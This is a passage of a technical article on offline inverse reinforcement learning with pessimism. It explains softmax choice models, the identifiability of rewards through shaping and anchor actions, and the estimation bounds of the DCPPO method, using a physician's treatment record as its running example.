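# Offline inverse reinforcement learning with pessimism from human demonstrations

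## The problem, the model of human choice, and the three steps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, someone assigns a numerical reward to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the way of acting that collects the largest total. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward that would explain the behaviour of a person who already acts with some skill. In the offline version, the analyst has only a fixed record of past choices and cannot question the person or try an action to see what happens.

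Such records are common. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments and drivers in traffic. Each log records the situation the person faced, what the person did and the situation that followed, but not the reward. An analyst may want to recover the reward to understand the trade-offs the person was making. Often the analyst also wants a policy, a rule for acting, that does well by that reward and perhaps better than the person did.

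Computing the policy is the risky step. Suppose a physician tried an unusual drug on three patients and all three happened to improve. A planner that uses the resulting estimates without correction will give the drug to everybody. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation and correct for it with pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of an action by an amount that bounds its likely error. Algorithms that can experiment raise the estimated values of uncertain actions instead, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, because trying an action soon shows whether the estimate was too high. With a fixed record, no such test is possible. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combined this kind of pessimism with reward inference.

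### A physician's record as a decision process

For example, a physician treating high blood pressure might see each patient eight times, once every three months. The state, s, is the patient's chart at a visit, which lists blood pressure, kidney function, age and current dose. The action, a, is the physician's decision to keep the dose, raise it or change the drug. Three months later the chart shows a new state, s′. One patient's eight visits form a trajectory, so n patients give n trajectories. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in a trajectory, which is 8 here.

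The standard mathematical description of such a sequence is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the horizon, a transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a) for each step h, and a reward rₕ(s, a), which Li and colleagues take to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are fixed, nothing earlier affects what comes next. This assumption is demanding in the physician's case because the state has to include any relevant medical history, such as an old stroke that changes how a patient responds to a drug.

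A policy πₕ(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the one the physician actually followed is the behaviour policy. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value Vₕ(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end, for someone who starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Qₕ(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

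Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′) | s, a]

Vₕ(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a | s) Qₕ(s, a)

V is zero after the last visit, so we can compute all the values backwards from visit eight to visit one. For the optimal policy, the average over actions in the second line becomes a maximum. The suboptimality of any other policy is the gap between the optimal V₁ and its own V₁, and the aim of the theory is to keep this gap small.

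Jin and colleagues consider data that include a reward for every visit. Li and colleagues consider the same kind of data without the rewards. The Bellman equation suggests how to recover them, because the reward equals the action value minus the expected value of the next state. An analyst who could infer the physician's action values from her choices could therefore calculate the rewards.

### The softmax choice model

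Reading values off choices needs an assumption about how values produce choices. Pure maximisation will not do. A person who always took the action with the highest Q would do the same thing in the same state every time, and a single pair of identical charts with different treatments would refute the model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a problem of statistical degeneracy, and both of the fields they survey escape it with the same formula:

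π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

In the softmax choice model, better actions are more likely, but no action has probability zero. Only differences in value matter, because the logarithm of π(a | s)/π(b | s) equals Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). With two actions, a gap of one unit gives probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, a gap of two units gives 88 and 12, and a tie gives an even split. Adding the same constant to every action value in a state does not change observable behaviour, so the analyst later has to fix the reward of one action, the anchor action, by assumption.

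Economists arrive at the formula by way of private information. On this account the physician does maximise, but what she maximises is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that she observes and the analyst does not. Let each shock follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), and let the shocks be independent. The chance that every total Q(s, a) + ε(a) falls below x is then a product of such terms, and the product collapses:

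Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a)))) = exp(−exp(−(x − log Σₐ exp Q(s, a))))

So the largest of the totals again has a Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The probability that action a has the largest total is the integral over x of the density of a's total at x times the probability that all the other totals are below x. With S = Σₐ exp Q(s, a), the integrand is exp Q(s, a) · exp(−x) · exp(−S exp(−x)), and its integral is exp Q(s, a)/S, the softmax formula.

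Machine learning researchers reach the same place without any hidden shocks. They suppose that the person picks a probability distribution q over actions and receives, on top of the expected value, a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy −Σ q(a) log q(a), which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. The problem in each state is to maximise

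Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log q(a) = Q(s, a) plus a constant that does not depend on the action, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Putting this solution back into the objective gives a maximum of log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Both accounts therefore have the same choice probabilities and the same state value,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

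a form known as log-sum-exp. (The private-shock version carries an extra 0.577, the mean of the Gumbel distribution, which disappears when one centres the shocks on zero.) Since the same V enters the Bellman equation in both cases, the action values agree as well, all the way back to the first visit. Kang proves the equivalence for processes that run for ever with discounting: the same reward and discount factor lead to the same action values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded trajectories. No quantity of charts could tell an analyst which account is true of the physician.

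Whether the computed policy would improve on a physician's decisions depends on why she departs from the choice the fitted values favour. Suppose she leaves the dose alone one time in four in a state where those values favour raising it. If she did so because she saw something the chart omits, such as an unsteady walk, her decisions were sound, and a policy that always raises the dose would do worse than she did. If she was in a hurry, the same policy would do better. Rawat and Rust hold the economists' view that people act optimally on what they privately observe, and they doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of a policy as such. They do cite work by Matejka and McKay that derives softmax choice from the cost of acquiring information, though only for one-off decisions. Li and colleagues write of bounded rationality, which is closer to the case of the hurried physician. Any promise that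 the computed policy will outperform the person assumes that her departures were mistakes, which the record cannot show.

Li and colleagues define V as the average of the action values under the person's own policy, rather than as their log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp exceeds this average by exactly the entropy of the policy in that state. For two actions worth 1 and 0, the log-sum-exp is 1.31, the average is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. The average makes sense if the person's randomness is error and brings her no benefit, and the log-sum-exp if she chooses after seeing information that affects her payoff. Li and colleagues remark that the choice of definition adds no complexity to their analysis. That is probably right for the proofs, but the definition does change the recovered reward. For the same action values, the two rewards differ by the discounted expected entropy at the next state.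 With two actions, this difference can reach 0.69 before discounting, on a reward scale that runs from 0 to 1. It is harmless only if the entropy is about the same in every state.

The formula also fixes the amount of noise relative to the rewards. At the last visit there is no future, so Q equals the reward and lies between 0 and 1. The physician can therefore be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose her best action as her worst. A real physician who almost never stops treatment at the last visit would exceed this limit. Rawat and Rust keep a scale parameter that divides every Q. As it shrinks towards zero, the person approaches always choosing the action with the highest Q, and as it grows, the choices approach uniform randomness.

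### How far ahead the person looks

People do not always give the future its full weight, and the model allows for this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The person's own Bellman equation becomes

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + γ · E[Vₕ₊₁(s′) | s, a]

The physician considers only the present visit if γ = 0, and counts every remaining visit as much as the present one if γ = 1. Kang, Rawat and Rust all write this factor as β, which Li and colleagues use for the multiplier of the uncertainty penalty.

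The discount factor is hard to infer from behaviour. For example, raising a dose may cause dizziness now and prevent a stroke later. A physician who doesn't raise it might be short-sighted, or she might look years ahead and consider dizziness very serious because elderly patients can fall. The best-known attempt to distinguish such cases is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each engine or keep it running. The state was the engine's mileage since its last replacement. Rust compared models of Zurcher with monthly discount factors of 0.9999 and 0, and concluded that the data clearly rejected the short-sighted model.

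In one of the main results, based on 4,292 bus-months from a group of 37 buses, the far-sighted model fit only slightly better than the short-sighted one, with log-likelihoods of −3,304.2 and −3,306.0 (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw mileage files, and the p-value rose to 0.078. Zurcher had more than twenty years of experience and was making one simple, repeated decision. If his decisions barely distinguish the two extremes of γ, a few hundred medical charts are unlikely to be enough to estimate a value in between. In practice analysts usually fix γ beforehand, and the method of Li and colleagues takes it as given.

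The paper models the physician's choices with the discounted equation but scores the final policy by undiscounted total reward. A policy can therefore beat the physician in two ways, by removing the randomness in her choices and by giving more weight to later rewards. Whether the second is an improvement depends on a judgement about whose time preference should count. Few people would object to it in treating blood pressure, but more might if the data recorded someone's own spending and saving.

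### How the task differs from its neighbours

The simplest way to use a record of choices is behavioural cloning, also known as imitation learning, which fits a function from states to actions without assuming that the actions were any good. This is enough to predict what this physician will do next month in the same clinic, but it doesn't explain why she acted, so it offers little guidance once circumstances change. Economists similarly distinguish "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which infer preferences. Rawat and Rust illustrate the difference with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time, so past behaviour contains almost no direct evidence about how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Economists could compute that response if they first estimated what buyers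 wanted. This requires the stronger assumption that the buyers, like the physician in the clinical case, were maximising something like the model's objective. If they were not, the inferred reward will be wrong even where the model reproduces every choice probability.

Learning from comparisons is more closely related, and the name of the 2023 method makes the two easy to confuse. In language-model training, "human feedback" usually means that a rater sees two answers and marks the better one. The data of Li and colleagues contain only the states a person passed through and the actions the person took, with no ratings or comparisons. With two actions and γ = 0, the softmax formula gives the probability of choosing a over b as 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which is the same formula that comparison methods usually fit. When γ is above zero, the two approaches differ. A rater judges the answers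 shown, but the physician's choice also depends on what she expects to follow from the action, so the analyst must remove the expected future value to recover the reward. Li and colleagues note that most earlier theory of learning from human feedback covered only single decisions with no later consequences.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods repeatedly guess a reward, compute the policy that suits it, compare the states that policy visits with those the expert visited, and adjust the guess. Finding the states a policy visits requires either known transition probabilities or a place to run the policy, and the offline analyst has neither. According to Rawat and Rust, classic maximum-entropy methods need the transition probabilities and few enough states to enumerate. Adversarial methods, which train a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, can do without the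 probabilities but need fresh samples from each new policy. A clinic cannot try each new policy on its patients to collect those samples, so the analyst has only the transitions that the physician's decisions produced.

### Origins, and the method in outline

The two halves of the method come from different academic fields. Rust had monthly odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, from late 1974 to May 1985, and estimated his model on 104 of them. In a footnote he described the work as solving the "inverse" of the usual replacement problem, inferring the objective from recorded states and decisions. His algorithm solved the whole planning problem again for every candidate set of parameters, which is slow when there are many states. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and deriving the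 values from them. The first step of the 2023 method derives from their approach.

Computer scientists took up the problem in 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it as inverse reinforcement learning. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random behaviour that matches the expert's on average. Rawat and Rust report that this method predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing in a study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. A 2010 version that handles chance events properly is almost the same model as Rust's with Gumbel shocks. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

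Pessimism had a separate history, in offline reinforcement learning with visible rewards. Jin and colleagues supplied its theory in December 2020, with guarantees that do not require the data to cover every state and action. Zhuoran Yang, one of the three, is also an author of the 2023 paper that brought the two lines together. Li and colleagues call the combined method Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization, or DCPPO, and it has three steps:

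1. Fit the softmax model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which gives estimates of the person's policy and action values.
2. Recover the reward from the Bellman equation, by a regression on the recorded transitions that takes each action value and removes the discounted value of the state that followed.
3. Plan backwards from the last step with the recovered reward, subtracting from each action's estimated value a penalty that is larger where the record is thinner.

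## What recorded choices can and cannot reveal about a reward

Even an infinitely long version of the physician's record would not determine her reward, although it would show exactly how often she takes each action for each chart and how often each new chart follows. Her choices reveal only differences between action values in the same state, and the analyst cannot calculate the reward until something else fixes the overall level of the values in each state.

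### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

This change is potential shaping. The person receives Φ(s) for being in s and pays back, on average, the discounted Φ of the next state. Her behaviour stays the same, and the proof is short. Add Φ(s) to every action value in s, so that Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The state value rises by the same amount, whether V is the log-sum-exp of the action values or their average. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the new reward is then

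r̃(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′) + Φ(s′) | s, a] = r(s, a) + Φ(s) + γ · E[V(s′) | s, a] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

because the two terms in E[Φ(s′)] cancel. So Q̃ solves the Bellman equation for r̃. Every action value in a state has risen by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities do not change. With a finite horizon Φ may differ from visit to visit, provided it is zero after the last one.

Shaping is also the only ambiguity, as long as the transition probabilities and γ stay fixed. With V as the log-sum-exp, the softmax formula says that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

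r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a]

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour share the first term on the right. They can differ only through their state values V₁ and V₂, so their difference is a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a version for people who value entropy and showed that the behaviour does not constrain V. For any function v, exactly one reward has v as its state value and the observed π as its softmax policy.

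Recorded choices alone cannot determine every reward. With 1,000 charts and three possible actions for each, there are 3,000 unknown rewards. The three choice probabilities for each chart sum to one, so only two of them are independent. That gives 2,000 independent numbers, one too few for each chart.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward log π(a | s). Rawat and Rust point out that this "estimate" fits any behaviour perfectly but is not the true reward. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction because the road leads home. Under this reward, he likes the left turn itself. If the council rerouted the road, he would stop turning left, but a model with this reward would predict that he continues. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way.

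The driver example shows why the ambiguity matters even though it doesn't affect the fit. Shaped rewards predict the same behaviour under the recorded transition probabilities but, in general, different behaviour under others. However, Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues in which some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every compatible reward. An analyst with a specific change in mind may therefore not need to recover the full reward.

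### Fixing the level with an anchor action

Economists usually deal with the missing levels by assuming a value for the reward of one action, the anchor a₀, in every state. Here we set that value to zero. The other rewards then follow in three steps, which Kang also attributes to Magnac and Thesmar.

The first is already familiar: the log-odds of each action against the anchor give the difference Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

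Next comes the state value. By the softmax formula, Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). By the Bellman equation with a zero reward, Q(s, a₀) = γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀]. Equating the two gives

V(s) = γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s)

The equation no longer contains the unknown reward. Its last term is large where the person rarely takes the anchor, because she must have a much better option there. With eight visits, the analyst solves the equation backwards from the last visit. For a process that never ends, applying the right-hand side to any two candidates for V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, so only one V can satisfy the equation.

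The reward is then found by subtraction. V gives the anchor's value, the log-odds give all the other action values, and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a]. For example, suppose that at her last visit the physician takes the anchor with probability 0.27 and the only alternative with probability 0.73. Then V = −log 0.27 = 1.31, and the alternative's value is 1.31 + log 0.73 = 1.00. Its reward is also 1.00 because no visits follow. This example uses exact probabilities, whereas step one has to estimate the log-odds from a limited record. The second move also requires knowledge of what follows the anchor in every state, so a record in which the person hardly ever takes it is a poor basis for the calculation.

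The method needs an anchor action whose reward is the same in every state, but that reward does not have to be zero. If it is a constant c, every recovered reward is too low by c, which lowers every policy's total equally over a fixed number of visits.

Replacing a bus engine, Kang's example, is a good candidate because a new engine costs about the same whether the old one has run 100,000 miles or 300,000. (Rust estimated the replacement cost from the data, which he could do because he restricted maintenance costs to simple functions of mileage. Such a restriction can also supply the missing information.) Leaving is another good candidate. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments, where a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story, good or bad. The physician has no such action. Keeping the dose is fine for a patient with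 normal blood pressure but harmful for one whose pressure is dangerously high. If we set both rewards to zero, we would misrepresent what she cares about, and we could not detect the error from her choices.

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that it rules out no pattern of behaviour. But Rawat and Rust are right to object to treating it as a formality, because anyone who uses the reward under new conditions relies on the assumption being true. They mention one of the weaker versions, by van der Laan and colleagues, which requires only some known policy, possibly a mixture of actions, whose expected reward is zero in every state.

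### Zero reward and zero value are different assumptions

DCPPO also uses an anchor, but Li and colleagues set the action value to zero, assuming Q(s, a₀) = 0 for every state. They say this does not affect their further analysis. The two assumptions coincide if the person is wholly short-sighted, because the action value is then the reward, but otherwise Q(s, a₀) also includes future rewards.

Taken literally, the assumption that Q(s, a₀) = 0 is very strong. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no action value is negative. If γ is above zero, Q(s, a₀) can be zero only when the anchor action gives no immediate reward and every state that can follow it has value zero. A state's value here is the average of its action values, so in such a state they are all zero, and a person who follows the softmax model chooses uniformly at random. If the anchor is keeping the dose, the physician must pick treatments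 at random at every visit that follows a kept dose. An exit that ends the trajectory satisfies the assumption, but hardly any ordinary action does.

The more charitable reading is that Q(s, a₀) = 0 is only a convention, and that the analyst subtracts the anchor's true value from every action value in the state. This is shaping with Φ(s) = −Q(s, a₀), and the Bellman equation then gives the reward

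r(s, a) − Q(s, a₀) + γ · E[Q(s′, a₀) | s, a]

For a planner that uses the person's γ and the recorded transition probabilities, this reward ranks policies exactly as the true one does. DCPPO, however, fits the person with γ and plans without discounting. Over a whole trajectory, the shaping terms then add up to

Φ₁(s₁) + (1 − γ) · [Φ₂(s₂) + … + Φ_H(s_H)]

The first term makes no difference because the starting state is fixed, but the other terms matter. At γ = 0.9, the planner loses a tenth of the anchor's value each time it enters a state, so it undervalues states where even the anchor has a high value. This distortion disappears only when γ = 1.

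The linear version of DCPPO has another problem, even at γ = 1. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers, called features, which are all zero for the anchor. Any linear fit therefore assigns the anchor a value and a reward of zero. But under the convention, the anchor's reward should be minus the discounted expected value of the next state, which is usually not zero. The fitted reward is therefore not a shaped version of the true one, and the guarantee that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged no longer applies.

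An example with two visits shows the problem. At the seventh visit, raising the dose gives a reward of 1 and leads to chart B, where both actions give 0. Keeping the dose gives 0 and leads to chart A, where raising gives 0.8 and keeping gives 0. Let γ = 1. The physician raises the dose 69 per cent of the time at chart A, so the chart's value to her is 0.55 under Li and colleagues' definition. At the seventh visit, keeping therefore has a value of 0.55 and raising has a value of 1. Setting the value of keeping, the anchor action, to zero changes these to 0 and 0.45. The planner then adds the highest reward available at the last visit, which is 0.8 at chart A and 0 at chart B.

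| Reward used at the seventh visit | Keep: reward | Keep: best total | Raise: reward | Raise: best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shaped reward | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Anchor's reward also set to zero | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The shaped reward preserves the true advantage of raising, 0.20. But if the anchor's reward is also set to zero, the planner keeps the dose and loses 0.20, and no amount of data would correct the error. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theorems because they assume that the true values satisfy the condition. If the anchor's true reward is zero, the analyst can easily fix the error by working backwards and adding γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀] to every action value in s before recovering the reward. In the example, this restores 0.55 and 1, and therefore the true rewards.

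### A person who does not look ahead

Suppose a completely short-sighted person (γ = 0) encounters two states. Every action gives a reward of 1 in state X and 0 in state Y, and she chooses uniformly among the actions in both. She does better in X, but her choices don't reflect this because she ignores where her actions lead. An analyst who sets the anchor's reward to zero concludes that every action in both states has zero reward.

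Now suppose a policy can decide at the first of eight visits whether to spend the other seven in X or in Y. The two options differ in value by 7, but the planner computes equal values for them. Pessimism does not prevent this error, because the uncertainty penalty covers errors that come from having too little data, and this error would be the same size with infinite data.

If a person looks ahead, her earlier choices would give some evidence of which state she prefers. Suppose that just before the last visit she has two actions with the same immediate reward, one leading to X and the other to Y. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds in favour of X are 0.9, so she chooses the action leading to X 71 per cent of the time. The analyst still has to separate a preference for X from a liking for the action that leads there, which is what most remedies that do without an anchor try to do.

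### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward does not depend on the action at all, any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues developed, builds on this idea by restricting the score of the classifier that compares expert and learner to the form

g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The term g is intended to recover the reward, and h the state value. When the learner matches the expert exactly, the best classifier does no better than chance, and the score equals log π(a | s). Kang observes that this is the same information the log-odds already provide, so whether g recovers the reward depends on whether the split into g and h is unique.

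Kang proves that it is, up to a constant, under four conditions. The reward depends only on the state, each action has a certain outcome, the states are suitably linked, and training reaches the exact equilibrium. Write Δ for the error in h and δ for the error in g. For every transition from s to s′,

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γ · Δ(s′) = 0

If two states can both follow s, they must have the same Δ. When chains of such pairs connect all the states, and every state can follow some other, Δ is the same everywhere and g differs from the reward by a constant.

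The argument fails if any one of the conditions is not met. If rewards can depend on actions, g can absorb any shaping term. If outcomes are random, the equation holds only on average over next states, and two actions may lead to different states with the same average Δ. If the states fall into unconnected groups, each group has its own constant. If training stops before reaching equilibrium, the score partly reflects the learner's policy rather than the expert's.

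When the conditions come close to holding, the approach can work well. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a reward from an adversarial imitation method was useless, while the reward from the new method let the ant learn to crawl. Medicine is a much worse fit, since treatments have direct costs and uncertain effects. The new method, like other adversarial methods, also cannot run offline. Keeping the restriction to state-only rewards would not resolve the case of X and Y, because at γ = 0 the term in Δ(s′) vanishes and any Δ is allowed.

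### The same reward under different conditions

A person's behaviour near the end of a task can supply the missing levels. At the last visit, only immediate rewards count. One visit earlier, the log-odds between two actions also include γ times the difference in the final values they lead to. If the reward is the same at both visits, the change in the log-odds isolates that difference. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy at each visit determines the reward up to a constant if the final reward is known, the running reward does not change over time, and different sequences of actions reach a wide enough variety of states. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the starting state can lead back to itself, and every state is at most d steps away, d + 1 decisions are enough. DCPPO lets the reward differ at every step, so it cannot use this information. The theorem would not help much with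 the physician anyway. If treatment continues after the eighth visit, she is still planning for visits beyond the end of the record.

Another way to identify the reward is to observe choices made under the same reward but with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor γ. Cao and colleagues prove that two such settings usually suffice to fix the reward up to a constant. Each setting gives one equation for every state and action. The reward is the same in both settings, so subtracting one set of equations from the other removes it and leaves a linear system with one equation per state and action and two unknown values per state. This system determines the reward if actions differ enough in their effects.

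In practice, transition probabilities must differ substantially between clinics to give a precise estimate of V(X) − V(Y). In the earlier example, where the choice at the last visit leads to X or Y, a second clinic might have a drug that raises one action's probability of leading to X by δ. The log-odds of choosing that action then change by γ · δ · (V(X) − V(Y)). With γ = 0.9, even odds and 1,600 recorded choices in each clinic, the standard error of that change is about 0.07. The resulting standard error for V(X) − V(Y), whose true value is 1, is about 0.16 if δ is 0.5 and about 4 if δ is 0.02. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of how well conditioned the linear system is. If γ = 0 in both clinics, the change is always zero, so varying the drugs would not reveal that X is better, although the choices of a far-sighted colleague who shared the physician's aims might.

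Someone who has not yet collected the demonstrations can choose environments that will reveal more about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses, from a fixed list of environments, where an expert will demonstrate next. The learner first cycles through the list until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty about the parts of the reward that affect the best policy somewhere on the list. They prove that, after the opening phase, the worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the list's length. In an environment outside the list, there can be an additional loss that never shrinks, if acting well there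 depends on something that none of the listed environments reveals.

In simulations with 20 states, five actions and ten environments that differed from one another to varying degrees, each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was tested on 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.126 when the learner actively chose environments from the start and 0.196 when it rotated through them. Inverse reinforcement learning from a single environment had a loss of 0.244, compared with 0.200 for behavioural cloning, so a reward inferred under one set of conditions transferred less well than a copy of the expert's behaviour. When the ten environments differed from one another by about the same amount, active choice made little difference (0.029 against 0.032).

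In a second test, with 100 mazes, the active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in them. Because this expert looked ahead, the learner could infer from the wandering that no reachable square was better than any other. The short-sighted person's uniform choices in X and Y don't support this inference.

These experts followed the softmax model exactly, and the learner could compute the best policy in every environment. The version that chose actively from the start also did better than the two-phase version, although the proofs cover only the latter. When returning to the expert after each round is impractical, Villin and colleagues suggest choosing all the environments in advance, using a reward of zero in place of the missing estimate. This suits offline work best because it produces a fixed record designed to be informative.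 An analyst with an existing record has to look for accidental variation, such as a drug shortage or a change in clinic rules, and assume that the physician understood the new conditions and wanted the same things as before.

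## Step one: estimating the person's policy and values

In the arguments about anchors and shaping, we assumed that the physician's choice probabilities were known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from n trajectories and then convert them into action values. A modest number of trajectories is often enough to estimate the probabilities, but estimating the values can take far more, because a small error in a small probability causes a large error in the action's value.

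### Logistic regression on the recorded choices

At each visit the record contains n charts, s₁ to sₙ, and the n actions the physician took, a₁ to aₙ. Any candidate function Q gives each of those actions a probability through the softmax formula. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

L(Q) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) − log Σₐ exp Q(sᵢ, a)]

Li and colleagues maximise this separately for each visit, over a class of functions the analyst chooses in advance. The formula does not use the patients' next charts.

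If Q is linear in features, so that Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ, the problem is multinomial logistic regression, which standard statistical software solves. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Σᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) φ(sᵢ, a)

For each feature, the fitted model's expected total equals the total over the actions the physician took. The matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood is minus an average of covariance matrices, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum. Choice probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so all features are set to zero for the anchor action to fix the overall level of those values.

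With a separate parameter for every chart and action, the policy can be fitted by counting. Suppose 40 patients had the same chart, and the physician raised the dose for 30 and kept it for 10. The fitted probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the value of raising relative to keeping is log 3 = 1.10, with a standard error of 0.37. Also relative to keeping, the state value is 0.82 if defined as the probability-weighted average of the action values and 1.39 if defined as their log-sum-exp.

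Li and colleagues also restrict every function in the class to values between 0 and H. Since the anchor's value is zero, no action can be less likely than the anchor. With three actions and "keep the dose" as the anchor, the model's probability for "keep the dose" could never exceed one third, however often the physician chooses it. If the anchor is a common choice, the analyst has to allow relative values from −H to H.

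### Behavioural cloning, with the logits read as values

Estimating the policy this way is ordinary behavioural cloning, in which a classifier computes a score for each action, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. DCPPO adds the claim that these logits are the physician's expected future rewards. The classifier can predict the physician's actions accurately even if this claim is false, so accurate predictions do not confirm it.

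In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that fitting a class of policies by maximum likelihood is equivalent to solving the min-max inverse reinforcement learning problem over rewards of the form log π(a | s), multiplied by the noise scale. Min-max inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best achievable total of reward and entropy. The log π(a | s) form gives every state a value of zero, so the driver simply likes left turns. Cloning is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning that sets the level of the state values arbitrarily.

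They also consider fitting a class of rewards by maximum likelihood. With random outcomes and a finite record, this no longer matches the min-max problem, and the likelihood is no longer concave in general. The min-max problem stays convex, but solving it requires access to the environment. DCPPO avoids both difficulties by fitting Q instead of the reward. This requires features that can express everything the physician expects to follow from an action. Li and colleagues guarantee this by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which the expected value of the next state is always linear in the same features. Without that assumption, a simple reward can produce a complicated Q. For example, a reward that depends only on blood pressure might lead to action values that depend on kidney function, age and everything else that affects future blood pressure.

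### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 bounds the errors in the policy and in the values. Let |A| be the number of actions, δ the accepted probability that the bounds fail, and N the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every visit,

average of ‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ C · log(HN/δ) / n

average of ‖Q̂ − Q‖₁² ≤ C · H² e^(2H) |A|² · log(HN/δ) / n

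Hats mark estimates, C is a constant, and ‖ ‖₁ sums the absolute errors over the actions. The averages are over the charts in the record, so neither bound limits the error on charts the physician never saw. For a linear class with d features, log N grows roughly as d log n, so both squared errors fall almost as fast as 1/n.

The policy bound comes from comparing the likelihoods of the true policy π and a wrong policy π̄. Let D be the squared Hellinger distance between them, averaged over states, where the distance at state s is Σₐ (√π̄(a | s) − √π(a | s))². Maximum likelihood chooses π̄ over π only if π̄ gives the n recorded choices a higher probability. The ratio of the probability under π̄ to that under π has an expected square root of (1 − D/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD/2). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is also at most exp(−nD/2). If there are N candidate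 policies, including π, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate with D above 2 log(N/δ)/n has a higher likelihood than π, so the maximum likelihood estimate has D no larger than this.

This argument does not involve the size of the action values, so the policy bound has no exponential factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a similar result by Dylan Foster and colleagues for whole trajectories. When the policy class contains the expert's policy and is not too complex, the squared Hellinger distance between the cloned and expert trajectory distributions also falls as 1/n.

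### Where the exponential comes from

With the anchor's value at zero, each action value is a difference of two logarithms:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)

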